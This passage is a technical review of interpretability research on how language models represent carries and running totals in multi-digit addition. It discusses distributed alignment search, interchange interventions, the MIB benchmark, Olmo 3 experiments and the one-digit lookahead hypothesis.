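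To train R, the researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program, called a causal model, and uses it to work out the answer y* that each swap should give. For the carry swap from 318 + 427 into 243 + 314, y* is 567. Training then minimises

L(R) = −Σ log p(y* | base, h_new)

where p is the probability that the network gives y* after the swap, and the sum runs over all the training pairs. The network's own weights stay frozen, so only the rotation changes. The interchange accuracy is most informative on pairs that the search hasn't seen.

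The researcher still has to choose m. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, trying every value would mean thousands of training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, avoid this with boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation. It replaces the sharp edge between swapped and unswapped coordinates with a gradual one. For a single variable whose region begins at the first coordinate, the mask is approximately

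M_j = sigmoid((b − j) / β)

where j is the coordinate's number, b is a learned boundary and β sets the width of the edge. With b = 100 and β = 10, coordinate 90 takes 73 per cent of its value from the source, and coordinate 110 takes 27 per cent. Training can therefore move the boundary in small steps. As it proceeds, β shrinks and the edge sharpens, and for the final test every M_j becomes exactly 0 or 1.

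Wu and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, using the task of deciding whether a price fell between two limits. A causal model that checks the price against each limit separately reached an interchange accuracy of 86 per cent, about the same as Alpaca's own accuracy on the task. Causal models of two other methods, one based on the midpoint of the range, reached at most 72 per cent. Each successful variable took up 5 to 10 per cent of the dimensions. The result shows that boundless DAS can find this kind of yes-or-no variable in a pretrained model, and comparing a price with a limit is much like comparing a column sum with 10 to decide whether to carry.

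### When a high score misleads

Because DAS is trained to produce the predicted answers, it might succeed by exploiting accidental structure in the network. Geiger and colleagues tested this on untrained networks that could only guess, and DAS scored above chance only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Wu and colleagues did a similar test on an untrained model the size of Alpaca. DAS's best score was 69 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero when they changed the prompts.

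A high-scoring subspace in a real model can also represent something other than the variable being tested. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace in BERT, a 2018 language model, that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". They then trained another rotation inside that subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. A later part of the network could have used those identities to work out whether one word implied the other.

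The same thing could happen with a carry. Suppose a subspace held only the two units digits, and a later MLP computed the carry from them. If the units digit of the answer reached the output by another route, swapping the subspace could change the tens digit exactly as swapping the carry itself would.

### The carry task in a public benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, includes a search for the carry in two-digit addition. Its prompts are questions such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" In its causal model, the variable to find is the carry into the tens:

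c_1 = 1 if t_0 ≥ 10, otherwise 0

answer = 10 × (t_1 + c_1) + (t_0 mod 10)

If the source has a carry and the base doesn't, swapping in the source's c_1 should raise the base's answer by exactly 10. The benchmark provides 34,400 training examples for addition and includes four models. It normally uses a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75 per cent right. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports carry scores for two of the models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the interchange accuracy in per cent, first averaged over layers and then for the best layer.

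| What the method swaps | Gemma 2, average | Gemma 2, best | Llama 3.1, average | Llama 3.1, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 29 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| Selected neurons | 33 | 43 | 47 | 58 |
| Selected principal components | 32 | 44 | 37 | 56 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 32 | 44 | 38 | 55 |
| Directions learned by DAS | 31 | 35 | 54 | 65 |
| DAS with a non-linear step | – | – | 53 | 65 |

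Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that break an activation into many features, few of which are active at once. DAS does best in Llama but has no advantage in Gemma.

Even Llama's 65 per cent is weak evidence, because a swap that did nothing would score about 50 per cent on randomly drawn pairs. The carry scores are also low compared with others in the benchmark. On multiple-choice questions, DAS averaged 94 per cent in Llama for the variable that holds the chosen answer and 77 per cent for the one that holds its place in the list.

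The best evidence for a carry comes from the last token of the prompt, but MIB warns that what looks like a carry there is probably the tens digit of the answer. Llama normally writes a two-digit answer as one token, so the last position must contain both digits before the model writes anything. A score can distinguish a carry from a copied digit only to the extent that the test includes pairs whose tens-column sums end in different digits.

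One team in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe looked for more complicated representations by adding a non-linear function, tanh, to DAS. In Llama, this raised the average score for a city's continent from 75 to 84 per cent and for its country from 58 to 70 per cent, but did not improve the score for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find variables that the model doesn't have, so a gain on the carry would have needed further checks.

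### A stricter test in Olmo 3

Dalton ran a harder test on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers have published versions from successive stages of its training. They trained the model first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then to prefer better answers to worse ones (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program can check. Dalton looked for internal carries in the SFT and final versions.

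The carries could be decoded with probes, but not very well. At the end of the prompt, the probes predicted the carry into a column with an average accuracy of 71 per cent in the SFT version and 74 per cent in the final one, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the model's written working, their accuracy was 57 and 61 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Yan's probes in Llama 3 came close to 100 per cent, but Dalton trained each probe on at most 192 problems.

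Dalton then used the probes' directions to steer the model. If u is the direction for the incoming carry, c is the true carry and μ_0 and μ_1 are the average positions along u without and with a carry, the new activation is

h′ = h + (μ_(1−c) − h·u) u

This moves the activation to the average position for the opposite carry without changing it in any other direction. As a control, Dalton pushed the activation equally far in random directions at right angles to u. Across 73 problems, steering along u changed the model's preference for the answer with the opposite carry by 0.004 nats more than the controls in the SFT version, and by −0.002 in the final version. A change of 0.004 nats raises the odds of an answer by 0.4 per cent, and neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero. The directions may have been poor estimates. With 4,096 dimensions and fewer than 200 examples, many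 directions separate the training examples perfectly, and the one a probe finds need not be the one the model uses.

For boundless DAS, Dalton built matched pairs of four-digit sums with opposite carries into the tens or hundreds but the same result digit in the column to the right. For example, in 2431 + 1245 = 3676 and 5128 + 3618 = 8746, the units sum to 6 and 16. Moving the carry from the second sum into the first should raise the tens digit from 7 to 8. This doesn't create a carry into the hundreds, so the only correct result is 3686.

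A swap counts as a success only if the model gives this exact answer, so a swap that corrects the tens digit but makes another digit wrong fails. A swap with no effect also fails, because the two carries always differ. This makes the scores look much worse than MIB's. A swap that succeeded on 12.5 per cent of pairs with opposite carries, and did no damage on pairs with matching carries, would score about 57 per cent on randomly drawn pairs.

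Dalton trained the search on 1,024 pairs, used another 256 to choose among four layers and two positions, and tested the result on 64 new pairs.

| Version | Dimensions swapped, of 4,096 | Gave the exact predicted answer | Changed the target digit | Kept every other digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,137 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 62.5% |
| Final | 2,102 | 12.5% | 14.1% | 90.3% |

The exact answer appeared for one pair in the SFT version and eight in the final version. A more lenient criterion would hardly have raised these scores, since the target digit rarely changed. Olmo's ordinary mistakes can't explain the low scores either, because both versions solve roughly 80 per cent of four-digit sums. The selected region also covers half of the dimensions, which is suspiciously large for a simple carry. Alpaca's variables took up 5 to 10 per cent.

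Dalton also tried replacing whole activations, which requires no learned directions. Dalton tested 31 layer boundaries and several lengths of text on 16 problems, then chose the eight tokens just before the calculation of the target column, at layer 27. On 64 new pairs, replacing these activations never produced the exact predicted answer. The average effect on the target digit was slightly negative in both versions, so the promising results on the first 16 problems were probably noise.

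A smaller sample of the model's own written working gave a more positive result. Swaps at layers 27 and 28 raised the log odds of the predicted digit by 0.21 to 0.38 nats on average, multiplying the odds by about 1.2 to 1.5. But the sample had only 15 pairs, and Dalton measured probabilities without letting the model continue writing. Dalton treats these results as exploratory.

### Hiding the carries that the model writes down

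Olmo often writes out its carries in phrases such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6". Dalton tested whether later steps depend on these phrases by leaving them in the text but blocking attention to them in every layer.

Dalton first hid one step of the written solution, kept the rest fixed, and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for later steps and for the answer. Hiding a step that adds an incoming carry had a larger effect in the DPO and final versions than in the SFT version. Most of the effect was on nearby steps. In the final version, hiding a step changed the predictions for the next step by an average of 1.42 nats per token, compared with only 0.02 for steps at least 11 places away.

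The models then continued the sums themselves, each starting from working that the final version had written. Hiding only the step that uses a carry changed that column's digit only slightly more often than hiding a random step. Dalton suspected that the model was recovering the carry from the previous step, which might contain "write 2, carry 1", and so hid both steps. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

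| Version continuing the sum | Nothing hidden | Both carry steps hidden | Two random steps hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9 | 57.1 | 89.3 |
| DPO | 78.6 | 60.7 | 71.4 |
| Final | 92.9 | 53.6 | 78.6 |

In every version, hiding both carry steps lowered accuracy more than hiding two random steps, but for the digit in the affected column, the difference was clear only in the final version. Hiding the carry steps also caused errors in other columns, and the DPO and final versions more often failed to finish normally, so the drop in accuracy doesn't reflect lost carries alone.

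Another experiment shows more directly that the models rely on the written working. On ten problems, the SFT version had written a solution with a wrong answer, although both it and the final version got the sum right when they answered directly. When Dalton gave both versions this faulty working, the SFT version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the final version on seven.

These results complicate the search for an internal carry. A model that has written "carry 1" can attend to that text when it reaches the next column, so it may not need to hold the carry in the activation that the researcher swaps. Even without a written carry, later layers can attend to the original digits and recompute it. Dalton's DAS swaps were at layer 7 of 32, which left many later layers that could do this.

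### Why the swaps might have failed

Dalton says the carry may be distributed or represented non-linearly, but notes that the experiments can't distinguish these explanations from a badly chosen location, a poorly trained search or a wrong assumption about the variable. The evidence supports some of these explanations more than others, though.

A curved representation is the least convincing explanation for all the failures together. If a quantity's values lie along a curve, a flat subspace may capture only part of it, so linear DAS can fail. But replacing the whole activation would move the quantity whatever its shape, and that failed too. The non-linear version of DAS did no better in Llama, which also counts against a curve, although tanh is only one simple kind of non-linearity.

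Too little training could explain the DAS result, but not the failure of the direct swaps, which involve no training. The rotation matrix for a 4,096-dimensional activation has 16.8 million entries, and 1,024 pairs are very few for fitting it. But MIB has over 30 times as many training examples, and DAS still found no convincing carry in Llama or Gemma, so more data alone may not be enough.

A carry spread over several places would explain why both kinds of swap failed. In the small adders of Quirke and colleagues, swapping one of several redundant heads had almost no effect, but swapping them together flipped the digit. Dalton's written carries show a similar pattern. Hiding one step had little effect, and hiding two had much more. But the redundancy in Dalton's case is in the text, so it is only indirect evidence about how the model stores a carry internally.

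It is just as plausible that Dalton searched in the wrong location. Dalton tried DAS at four layers and only two positions, and chose the settings for the direct swaps using 16 problems. Attention might fetch the carry only when the model is about to write the digit, after the position that Dalton swapped.

Finally, the model may have no separate carry variable. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with an exact units digit, and no swap could isolate a carry in a model that worked only in this way. Olmo's mistakes also suggest that it doesn't always calculate carries exactly. Its three versions solved 97 to 100 per cent of sums in which a carry passed through every column, but only 66 to 74 per cent of sums whose digits suggested carries but produced no long chain. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dalton's long chains seem to have been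 unusually easy, and one of them, 9999 + 1, was in the training data. Pretrained models can't all lack a carry variable, since other researchers have successfully steered carries in Qwen3-4B.

Wu and colleagues stress that a failed search doesn't prove that a variable is missing. To help tell whether the variable is missing or the search just didn't find it, researchers could begin with a swap that has to work. The model should answer directly, without written working, so that it can't read a carry from its own output. For example, the base could be 2431 + 1245 = 3676 and the source 2438 + 1248 = 3686. The addends differ only in their units digits, so copying the source's activations into the base run at every token position must produce 3686 if the model can solve the source. The researchers would then copy fewer positions and layers until the swap stopped working.

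| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Copying one position works, but at a place the earlier searches missed | Wrong location |
| No single position works, but several together do | A carry spread over several places |
| Copying one whole activation works, and DAS succeeds there once it has more pairs | Too little training |
| Copying one whole activation works, but only a non-linear search can isolate the carry, even with many more pairs | A curved representation |
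| Copying activations works, but no search isolates a carry that can be moved between unrelated sums | No separate carry variable |

For the last three rows, the search would need sources with different tens digits, such as 5128 + 3618 = 8746. Putting that sum's carry into the base should still give 3686, while copying the tens digit of its answer would give 3646. If a subspace passed this test, the researchers could train a second rotation inside it, as Geiger and colleagues did with BERT, to check whether the subspace held a carry or just the two units digits.

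## Running totals when three or more numbers are added

A model adding three or more numbers also has to combine them in some order. The order determines which partial sums it could hold and how large its carries get.

### Two orders for one sum

Someone adding 147 + 255 + 389 one number at a time gets a running total of 402 from the first two numbers, then adds 389 to reach 791. Adding column by column starts with 7 + 5 + 9 instead and never produces 402 as an intermediate result.

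| Column | Digits | t_i | c_i, column by column | c_i in 147 + 255 | c_i in 402 + 389 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 7, 5, 9 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (tens) | 4, 5, 8 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When three numbers are added one at a time, the carries from the two additions in each column add up to the carry in the column method, where all three digits are added at once. The same holds for k numbers, which take k − 1 additions, each with a carry of 0 or 1 per column. Keeping a running total therefore splits a large carry into steps of at most 1 without reducing the total amount carried.

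An interchange intervention can tell the two orders apart. Take 147 + 255 + 389 = 791 as the base and 214 + 132 + 521 = 867 as the source:

| What the swap moved | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | 791 |
| The running total of the first two operands (346) | 735 |
| The second operand alone (132) | 668 |
| The units column sum (7) | 777 |
| The tens column sum (6) | 681 |
| The carry into the tens (0) | 771 |
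| The whole answer | 867 |

A model could also mix the two methods by adding the first two operands column by column and leaving the carries for later. It would then hold the column sums 3, 9 and 12 instead of the total 402. Swapping only the units part would distinguish these cases. If the model holds column sums, the 12 becomes 6 and the answer is 396 + 389 = 785. If it holds a finished running total, 402 becomes 406 and the answer is 406 + 389 = 795.

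*The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that probes can read column sums from Qwen3-4B, but the two main studies of three-number sums looked only for running totals. Both used numbers that fit into a single token.

### Which pair a fine-tuned GPT-2 adds first

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The prompt, X+Y+Z=, has six tokens, and the model selects the total from a fixed set of answers. It solved the task perfectly, but it had 2,560 training examples for only 1,000 possible sums, so it may have memorised some of the sums.

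They wrote seven causal models, each with one intermediate quantity, and used DAS to look for that quantity in each of the 12 layers. DAS searched the activations at all six positions together, swapped up to 256 dimensions, and trained on 256,000 examples, 250 times as many as Dalton used for the carry. The table shows what each causal model predicts when the base is 4 + 2 + 8 = 14 and the source is 9 + 5 + 7 = 21.

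| Quantity swapped | Predicted answer | How well it fitted |
|---|---|---|
| X | 19 | High accuracy in layers 1 to 4 |
| Y | 17 | High accuracy in layers 1 to 4 |
| Z | 13 | High accuracy in layers 1 to 4, and better than X or Y after that |
| X + Y | 22 | The best of the three pairs, but only partly accurate in layers 5 to 10 |
| Y + Z | 16 | Less accurate than X + Y |
| X + Z | 18 | Less accurate than X + Y |
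| X + Y + Z | 21 | Perfect in every layer, and the only one that fitted in layer 11 |

The paper illustrates the test with 4 + 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 + 7, but this pair can't distinguish X + Y from Y + Z because swapping either sum should give 20. (The paper also gives 3 + 9 as 11, and so the new answer as 19.) Across all pairs, though, the test is much harder to pass by accident than a carry test. A swap that had no effect would match the prediction on only 10 per cent of random pairs for a single operand and about 7 per cent for a sum of two, compared with about 50 per cent for a carry.

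The perfect score for X + Y + Z is almost no evidence that the model has computed the sum, because swapping a region of the activations that contains all three operands gives the source's answer whether or not the model has added them yet. As with the carry, a region that holds X and Y separately would also pass the test for X + Y. In the middle layers, however, X + Y was easier to swap than X or Y alone, which is better evidence and suggests that the model has merged them for at least some sums.

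Pîslar and colleagues attribute the preference for X + Y to the direction of attention, since Y's position can access X but not Z. That is plausible, but they swapped activations at every position at once, so their results can't show that the running total is at Y. Swapping activations only at Y's position would test this.

The partial accuracies are also hard to interpret. A score of 70 per cent might mean that the model adds X and Y first on most sums, or that the hypothesis is a rough approximation on all of them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different hypotheses apply to different sums:

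1. For each hypothesis, they try the swap in both directions between every two sums and score the pair 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two swaps succeed.
2. They start with the sums that score best and collect as many as they can while keeping the average score above a chosen threshold.
3. They assign this set to the hypothesis that covers the most sums, then repeat the process with the sums that remain.

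Any sums left over go to X + Y + Z, which explains nothing. The strength of the combined explanation is the share that it does explain:

strength = 1 − (sums left to X + Y + Z) / 1,000

At layer 7, combinations of hypotheses explained more sums than any single hypothesis when the threshold was between 0.9 and 1. For example, "Y alone or X + Y" explained more sums than either of its parts. At a threshold of 0.8, combinations no longer had an advantage. On a second task, which used Boolean logic, one combination covered 75 per cent of inputs with perfect accuracy, while each of its parts covered at most 50 per cent.

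This fits a network that finishes adding X and Y at different layers for different sums. However, the method selects sums using the same swaps it then scores, and a combination has more chances to fit than a single hypothesis, so part of the gain could come from selection. The assignments can't be tested on new swaps, because there are only 1,000 sums and the method has already used every pair. A rule that predicted from the operands which sums belong together would be more convincing.

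### Three numbers gathered at the last token

Pretrained Llama models don't seem to need a running total at the second operand. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much of Llama-3-8B they could disable before it stopped solving A + B + C. The operands ranged from 0 to 100, and the intact model got 99.4 per cent of the sums right.

They first stopped the tokens from sharing information in the early layers. Ordinary ablation would also have destroyed what the model knows about the prompt, so they replaced the activation h_t at each position t with an average:

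new h_t = average of h_t over prompts with the same token at position t

In 42 + 20 + 15, the activation at 20 is replaced with an average over sums that have 20 as the second operand and random first operands. The average still encodes the number and its place in a three-number sum, but it contains no information about the 42. With four simpler replacements, such as copying the token's initial vector or averaging over random text, the model could not solve any sums.

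Mamidanna and colleagues then restricted the model further and measured faithfulness, the share of the intact model's correct sums that the restricted model also gets right.

| Layers | What the restricted model can do |
|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | No position has information about the other operands |
| 15 and 16 | Only the last position can read the others |
| 17 to 31 | Each position works alone |

Under these restrictions, the model kept a faithfulness of 99.5 per cent, as did Llama-3.1-8B. Faithfulness collapsed when the first stage extended to layer 15, or when the last position could attend to the others in only one layer. Every position could always attend to the marker at the start of the text, because the model fails without it.

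In the restricted model, the position of B can never read A, so it can't contain A + B. The model still gets nearly every sum right, which is strong evidence that it can add without building up a running total from token to token. The intact model might still compute one, since networks often contain redundant pathways.

The attention heads make a backup route less likely. Layers 15 and 16 have 64 heads in total, and with the rest of the model intact, just five of them were enough for 98.8 per cent accuracy. Three of those five attend from the last position to one operand each. If the position of B already held A + B, attending to A separately would add little.

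A running total could still form at the last position. The heads for the second and third operands are in layer 15, while the one for the first operand is in layer 16. Baeumel and colleagues had found the same timing in two-number sums, where the second operand arrived one layer before the first. The MLP in layer 15 could therefore add B and C before A arrives, the opposite order from the fine-tuned GPT-2. It's equally possible that later MLPs add all three at once or work with column sums. Mamidanna and colleagues didn't test these possibilities, so their result concerns where the model adds, not the order in which it does so.

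The restrictions don't suit every prompt format. On two-number sums, faithfulness was 85 per cent for "A+B=" but 100 per cent for "The sum of A and B is". It fell to 0.5 per cent for a word problem about cookies and 0.1 per cent for a line of Python. Those two prompts may need earlier exchanges between tokens to establish what to add. Models that split numbers into digits, such as Gemma and Qwen, would need a different version of the test. After Gemma2-2B was trained on carry chains, Peixu and colleagues found a head in it that combines digits at the second operand, before the "=" sign.

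### When a network does store intermediate results

A network can learn to compute a running total internally. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of up to five steps, such as "a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d". The arithmetic was modulo 23, which kept every result within one token. The model had to give the final value directly, and it got every chain of up to five steps right, 99 per cent of those with six, and nearly 90 per cent of those with seven.

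To test whether the model stored d, researchers changed the operands in two ways. Replacing the first two steps with "a=4+1, d=a+10" leaves d at 15, while "a=4+1, d=a+4" changes it to 9. They then patched in activations from the changed chains. When d stayed the same, the patches had an effect in the first two steps but little from the third step on. When d changed, they continued to have an effect. Later positions therefore depended on the value of d and hardly at all on the numbers that produced it. The model also failed completely when each token could attend only to its own step, but recovered quickly once the attention window reached the end of the previous step.

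The training data encouraged this model to store results, because each step used the result of the one before. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the order of the steps in training, accuracy on five-step chains fell to about 40 per cent. The errors suggested that the model was collecting the numbers and adding them directly. That works for "b=a-3", where 3 is subtracted wherever the step appears, but not for "b=3-a", which reverses the sign of everything in a. The model solved at least 90 per cent of five-step chains with no steps of this second kind, but at most 20 per cent of those with one. On three-step chains, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from nearly 100 to about 30 per cent as such steps became more common.

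Plain addition allows this shortcut. In A + B + C, no sign depends on an earlier result, so a model that gathers the operands at the end can skip A + B without losing anything. Even networks designed for longer internal chains may have difficulty sustaining them. Liang and Pan (2026) studied a model with extra internal steps before its answer in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* and found that on chains of four or more operations, it usually kept only the last one or two intermediate results.

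### Writing the running total out

A model that writes its running total doesn't have to keep it in its activations. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, used this to train small transformers that could add more numbers than they had seen in training. For 57 + 48 + 96 = 201, the model reads the padded operands and writes a series of totals, with the digits of each total in reverse:

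057+048+096=000>750>501>102

| Written by the model | Value | Addition at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | None |
| 750 | 57 | 0 + 57 |
| 501 | 105 | 57 + 48 |
| 102 | 201 | 105 + 96 |

Each step adds two numbers, the running total and the next operand, so the carry is always 0 or 1 however many operands there are. Writing the units first also lets the model work out each carry from the column it has just finished, even in the middle of a long chain of carries. If a and b are the digits added in that column and s is the digit the model wrote there, then a + b − s is 9 or 10 when the column produced a carry and −1 or 0 when it didn't.

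The model still has to find the right digits among hundreds of similar ones. Cho and colleagues gave each token two position labels, a technique they call position coupling. All digits in a column share one label. The other label links each operand to the total that the model must add it to, so 096 and 501 share a label in the example. During training, they shifted the labels by random amounts to give the model practice with the high labels that longer problems need.

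The models were trained on sums of two to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. Over several training runs, the standard model (six layers, eight heads) had a median accuracy of at least 67.8 per cent at every size up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The median for a smaller model (two layers, two heads) was at least 90 per cent. The largest problems require 1,023 tokens, and a single wrong token counts as a failure, so 90 per cent accuracy on them corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 tokens.

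Neither technique was enough by itself. Without written running totals, models got almost nothing right beyond the training range, even with column labels. With written totals but other position signals, they could add only up to about 13 numbers of 12 digits each.

Cho and colleagues also proved that one layer with four heads is enough for this method. The required vector size grows only logarithmically with the number of operands and their length. Because this model doesn't write the leading digit first, it avoids the long carry chains that caused trouble for the one-layer model of Quirke and Barez.

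The attention patterns suggest that writing running totals also changes the order of addition. In a model that wrote totals, the heads attended mostly to one digit of an operand and one digit of the previous total. A model that didn't write them attended to eleven digits at each step when given eleven operands, which looks like the column method. This evidence is only suggestive, because attention doesn't show what a model computes and because the test sums were just outside the training range, where models without written totals nearly always failed.

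The same approach extends to multiplication. The model first writes one partial product for each digit of the second number, then adds them with a running total, so carries in the adding stage are again 0 or 1. Satariyan and colleagues' model, which wrote no partial products, had to handle carries of up to 30. Cho and colleagues' models trained on numbers of up to ten digits and reached at least 78.55 per cent accuracy when multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15. But people had to design the working and the labels for each task, which requires knowing the structure of the problem in advance.

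### Writing column sums instead

More recent work has tried writing out the columns. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000. In one version, the model wrote the column sums before the answer. For 811 + 856 + 239 + 313, it listed the digits of each column and then wrote:

100(21)+10(10)+1(19)=2219

This means the model doesn't have to add digits and produce carries at the same time, but it must still do all the carrying, with carries of up to 3, while writing the answer from left to right. Writing out a running total avoids both difficulties if the units digit comes first.

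Zhao and colleagues mainly studied the order in which models learn the digits of the answer. Without written working, their models learned the thousands first and the units last, even when the answers in the training data began with the units. Their explanation is that, if the other operands are random, the units digit of one operand doesn't help predict the units digit of the answer, but a large hundreds digit makes a large total more likely. The model can therefore begin to improve on the thousands before it has learned to add. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit with a random one in training, the models never learned the lower digits properly.

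Training the models to write out column sums changed the course of learning but didn't make them learn the digits from the units upwards. A model can learn the digits in an unusual order and still add correctly, so this doesn't count against the method. Quirke and Barez's one-layer model, which added two numbers, learned the units first, so the order also depends on the task and the network.

Written working can fail for reasons unrelated to carrying. Zhao and colleagues found that ten open language models became less accurate when word problems had extra numbers to add, often because the models left out a number or used it twice. Either mistake can make the running total wrong even if each addition is correct.

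How much written steps help also depends on which model wrote them. Dalton compared direct answers with step-by-step answers in the three versions of Olmo 3, using two-number sums for which both answers finished. Only the final version improved significantly when it wrote out its steps, by 6.2 percentage points. Dalton then gave each version's steps to the others and asked for the answer. All three versions did better with the final version's steps than with the earlier versions' steps, and they did about equally well when given the same steps. In these models, later training seems to have improved the written steps more than the ability to use them.

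## One-digit lookahead as an explanation of addition errors

A model that answers a sum directly, without written working, has to determine any carry into the first digit before it writes anything. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues argue that pretrained models check only the next column to the right, and guess when that column doesn't determine the carry. Checking one column is usually enough for two numbers but becomes less reliable with more numbers, which would explain why models add two numbers well and ten badly.

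One-digit lookahead correctly predicts which two-number sums are hard. But the models do better on those sums than they could if they ignored the remaining columns. The accuracies that Baeumel and colleagues derive from one-digit lookahead are also incorrect, because their calculation treats every column sum as equally likely.

In a February 2025 preprint, Baeumel and colleagues covered Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, and left open whether larger models look further ahead. For the version published that November, they replaced Gemma-7B with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and added Llama-3-70B and an experiment that swapped internal activations. They now conclude that the limit applies "regardless of tokenization and size".

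### A guess from one column

The shortcut starts from the largest carry that k operands can produce, c_max = floor(9k/10). It then works out the carry into column i twice, from the column sum to its right:

lowest c_i = floor(t_(i−1) / 10)

highest c_i = floor((t_(i−1) + c_max) / 10)

The first line assumes that no carry reaches column i − 1, and the second assumes that the largest possible one does. If the two results agree, the carry is certain. If they differ, the model picks one at random, with equal chances, and writes (t_i + c_i) mod 10. These examples show the result for the hundreds digit:

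| Sum | t_1 | c_max | Possible c_2 | t_2 | Digit written | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 | 28 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 6 | 8 or 9 | 9 |

With k operands, the carry is uncertain when the last digit of the column sum is 11 − k or higher, so with ten operands it is certain only when that digit is 0.

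### What the probes could have missed

Baeumel and colleagues arrived at this idea by training linear probes on 4,500 two-operand sums and testing them on another 500. Each probe predicted one digit of the answer from the last token's activations at one layer, just before the model generated the hundreds digit. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes predicted the hundreds digit with high accuracy and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24 per cent in every layer. In Llama-3, they predicted all three digits well, as expected, since that model generates all three in one token.

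Baeumel and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that Mistral and Gemma disregard the units when they write the hundreds digit. This doesn't follow, because the units affect the hundreds digit only through whether they produce a carry. Suppose the activations encoded whether there was a carry and nothing else about the units. A probe's best prediction for the units digit of the answer would then be 0 when there is a carry, since 10 is the most common sum that produces one, and 9 when there isn't. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, nine sum to 10 and ten sum to 9, so these predictions would be right 19 per cent of the time. A score below 24 per cent is therefore compatible with a model that has computed the carry from the units.

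A better probe would predict the carry itself, as Yan did in Llama 3, and would use only sums whose tens digits add up to 9. In other sums, the carry from the units doesn't affect the hundreds digit, so representing it there would do little to improve a model's answer.

### Five kinds of carry

The most useful evidence comes from five sets of 100 two-operand sums, which cover every way a carry can affect or fail to affect the hundreds digit. The table shows the percentage of sums in which each model got that digit right. The Gemma-7B figures come from the preprint.

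| Tens and units | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens don't sum to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Units carry, tens stop it | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Tens produce a carry | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Tens sum to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77 | 81 | 68 | 94 | 100 |
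| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71 | 86 | 75 | 80 | 100 |

Mistral and the Gemma models are nearly perfect on the first three sets and much worse on the last two, where one-digit lookahead can't determine the carry. This is good evidence for the hypothesis. The number of carries doesn't explain the pattern, since the harder sets include sums like 256 + 142, which have no carries.

The scores on the last two sets also test a strict version of the hypothesis, in which the model ignores the units when it writes the hundreds digit. Such a model can't tell the two sets apart. If it adds a carry 70 per cent of the time when the tens sum to 9, it will score 70 per cent on the set with carries and at most 30 per cent on the set without. The two scores can't add up to more than about 100 per cent, however often the model adds a carry.

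They add up to 148 for Mistral, 167 for Gemma-7B, 143 for Gemma-2-2B and 174 for Gemma-2-9B. With 100 sums in each set, chance would typically move the total by about 7 points, so even 143 is far too high for a model that doesn't use the units digits. In Gemma-2-9B, a carry from the units raised the chance of the higher hundreds digit by at least 74 percentage points. The comparison would be cleaner if the sets paired sums with identical tens and hundreds digits, but the lack of pairing seems unlikely to explain differences this large.

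Baeumel and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B did better than expected on sums like 246 + 155, and they suggest that it tends to add a carry in ambiguous cases. If that were the whole explanation, its score on sums like 256 + 142 should have dropped to about 6 per cent, but it was 80 per cent.

The five sets do support the claim that information from the units reaches the hundreds digit unreliably. *The Shape of Addition* proposes that a model's estimate of the carry is slightly noisy, which could explain this unreliability because small errors matter most when the tens sum to 9.

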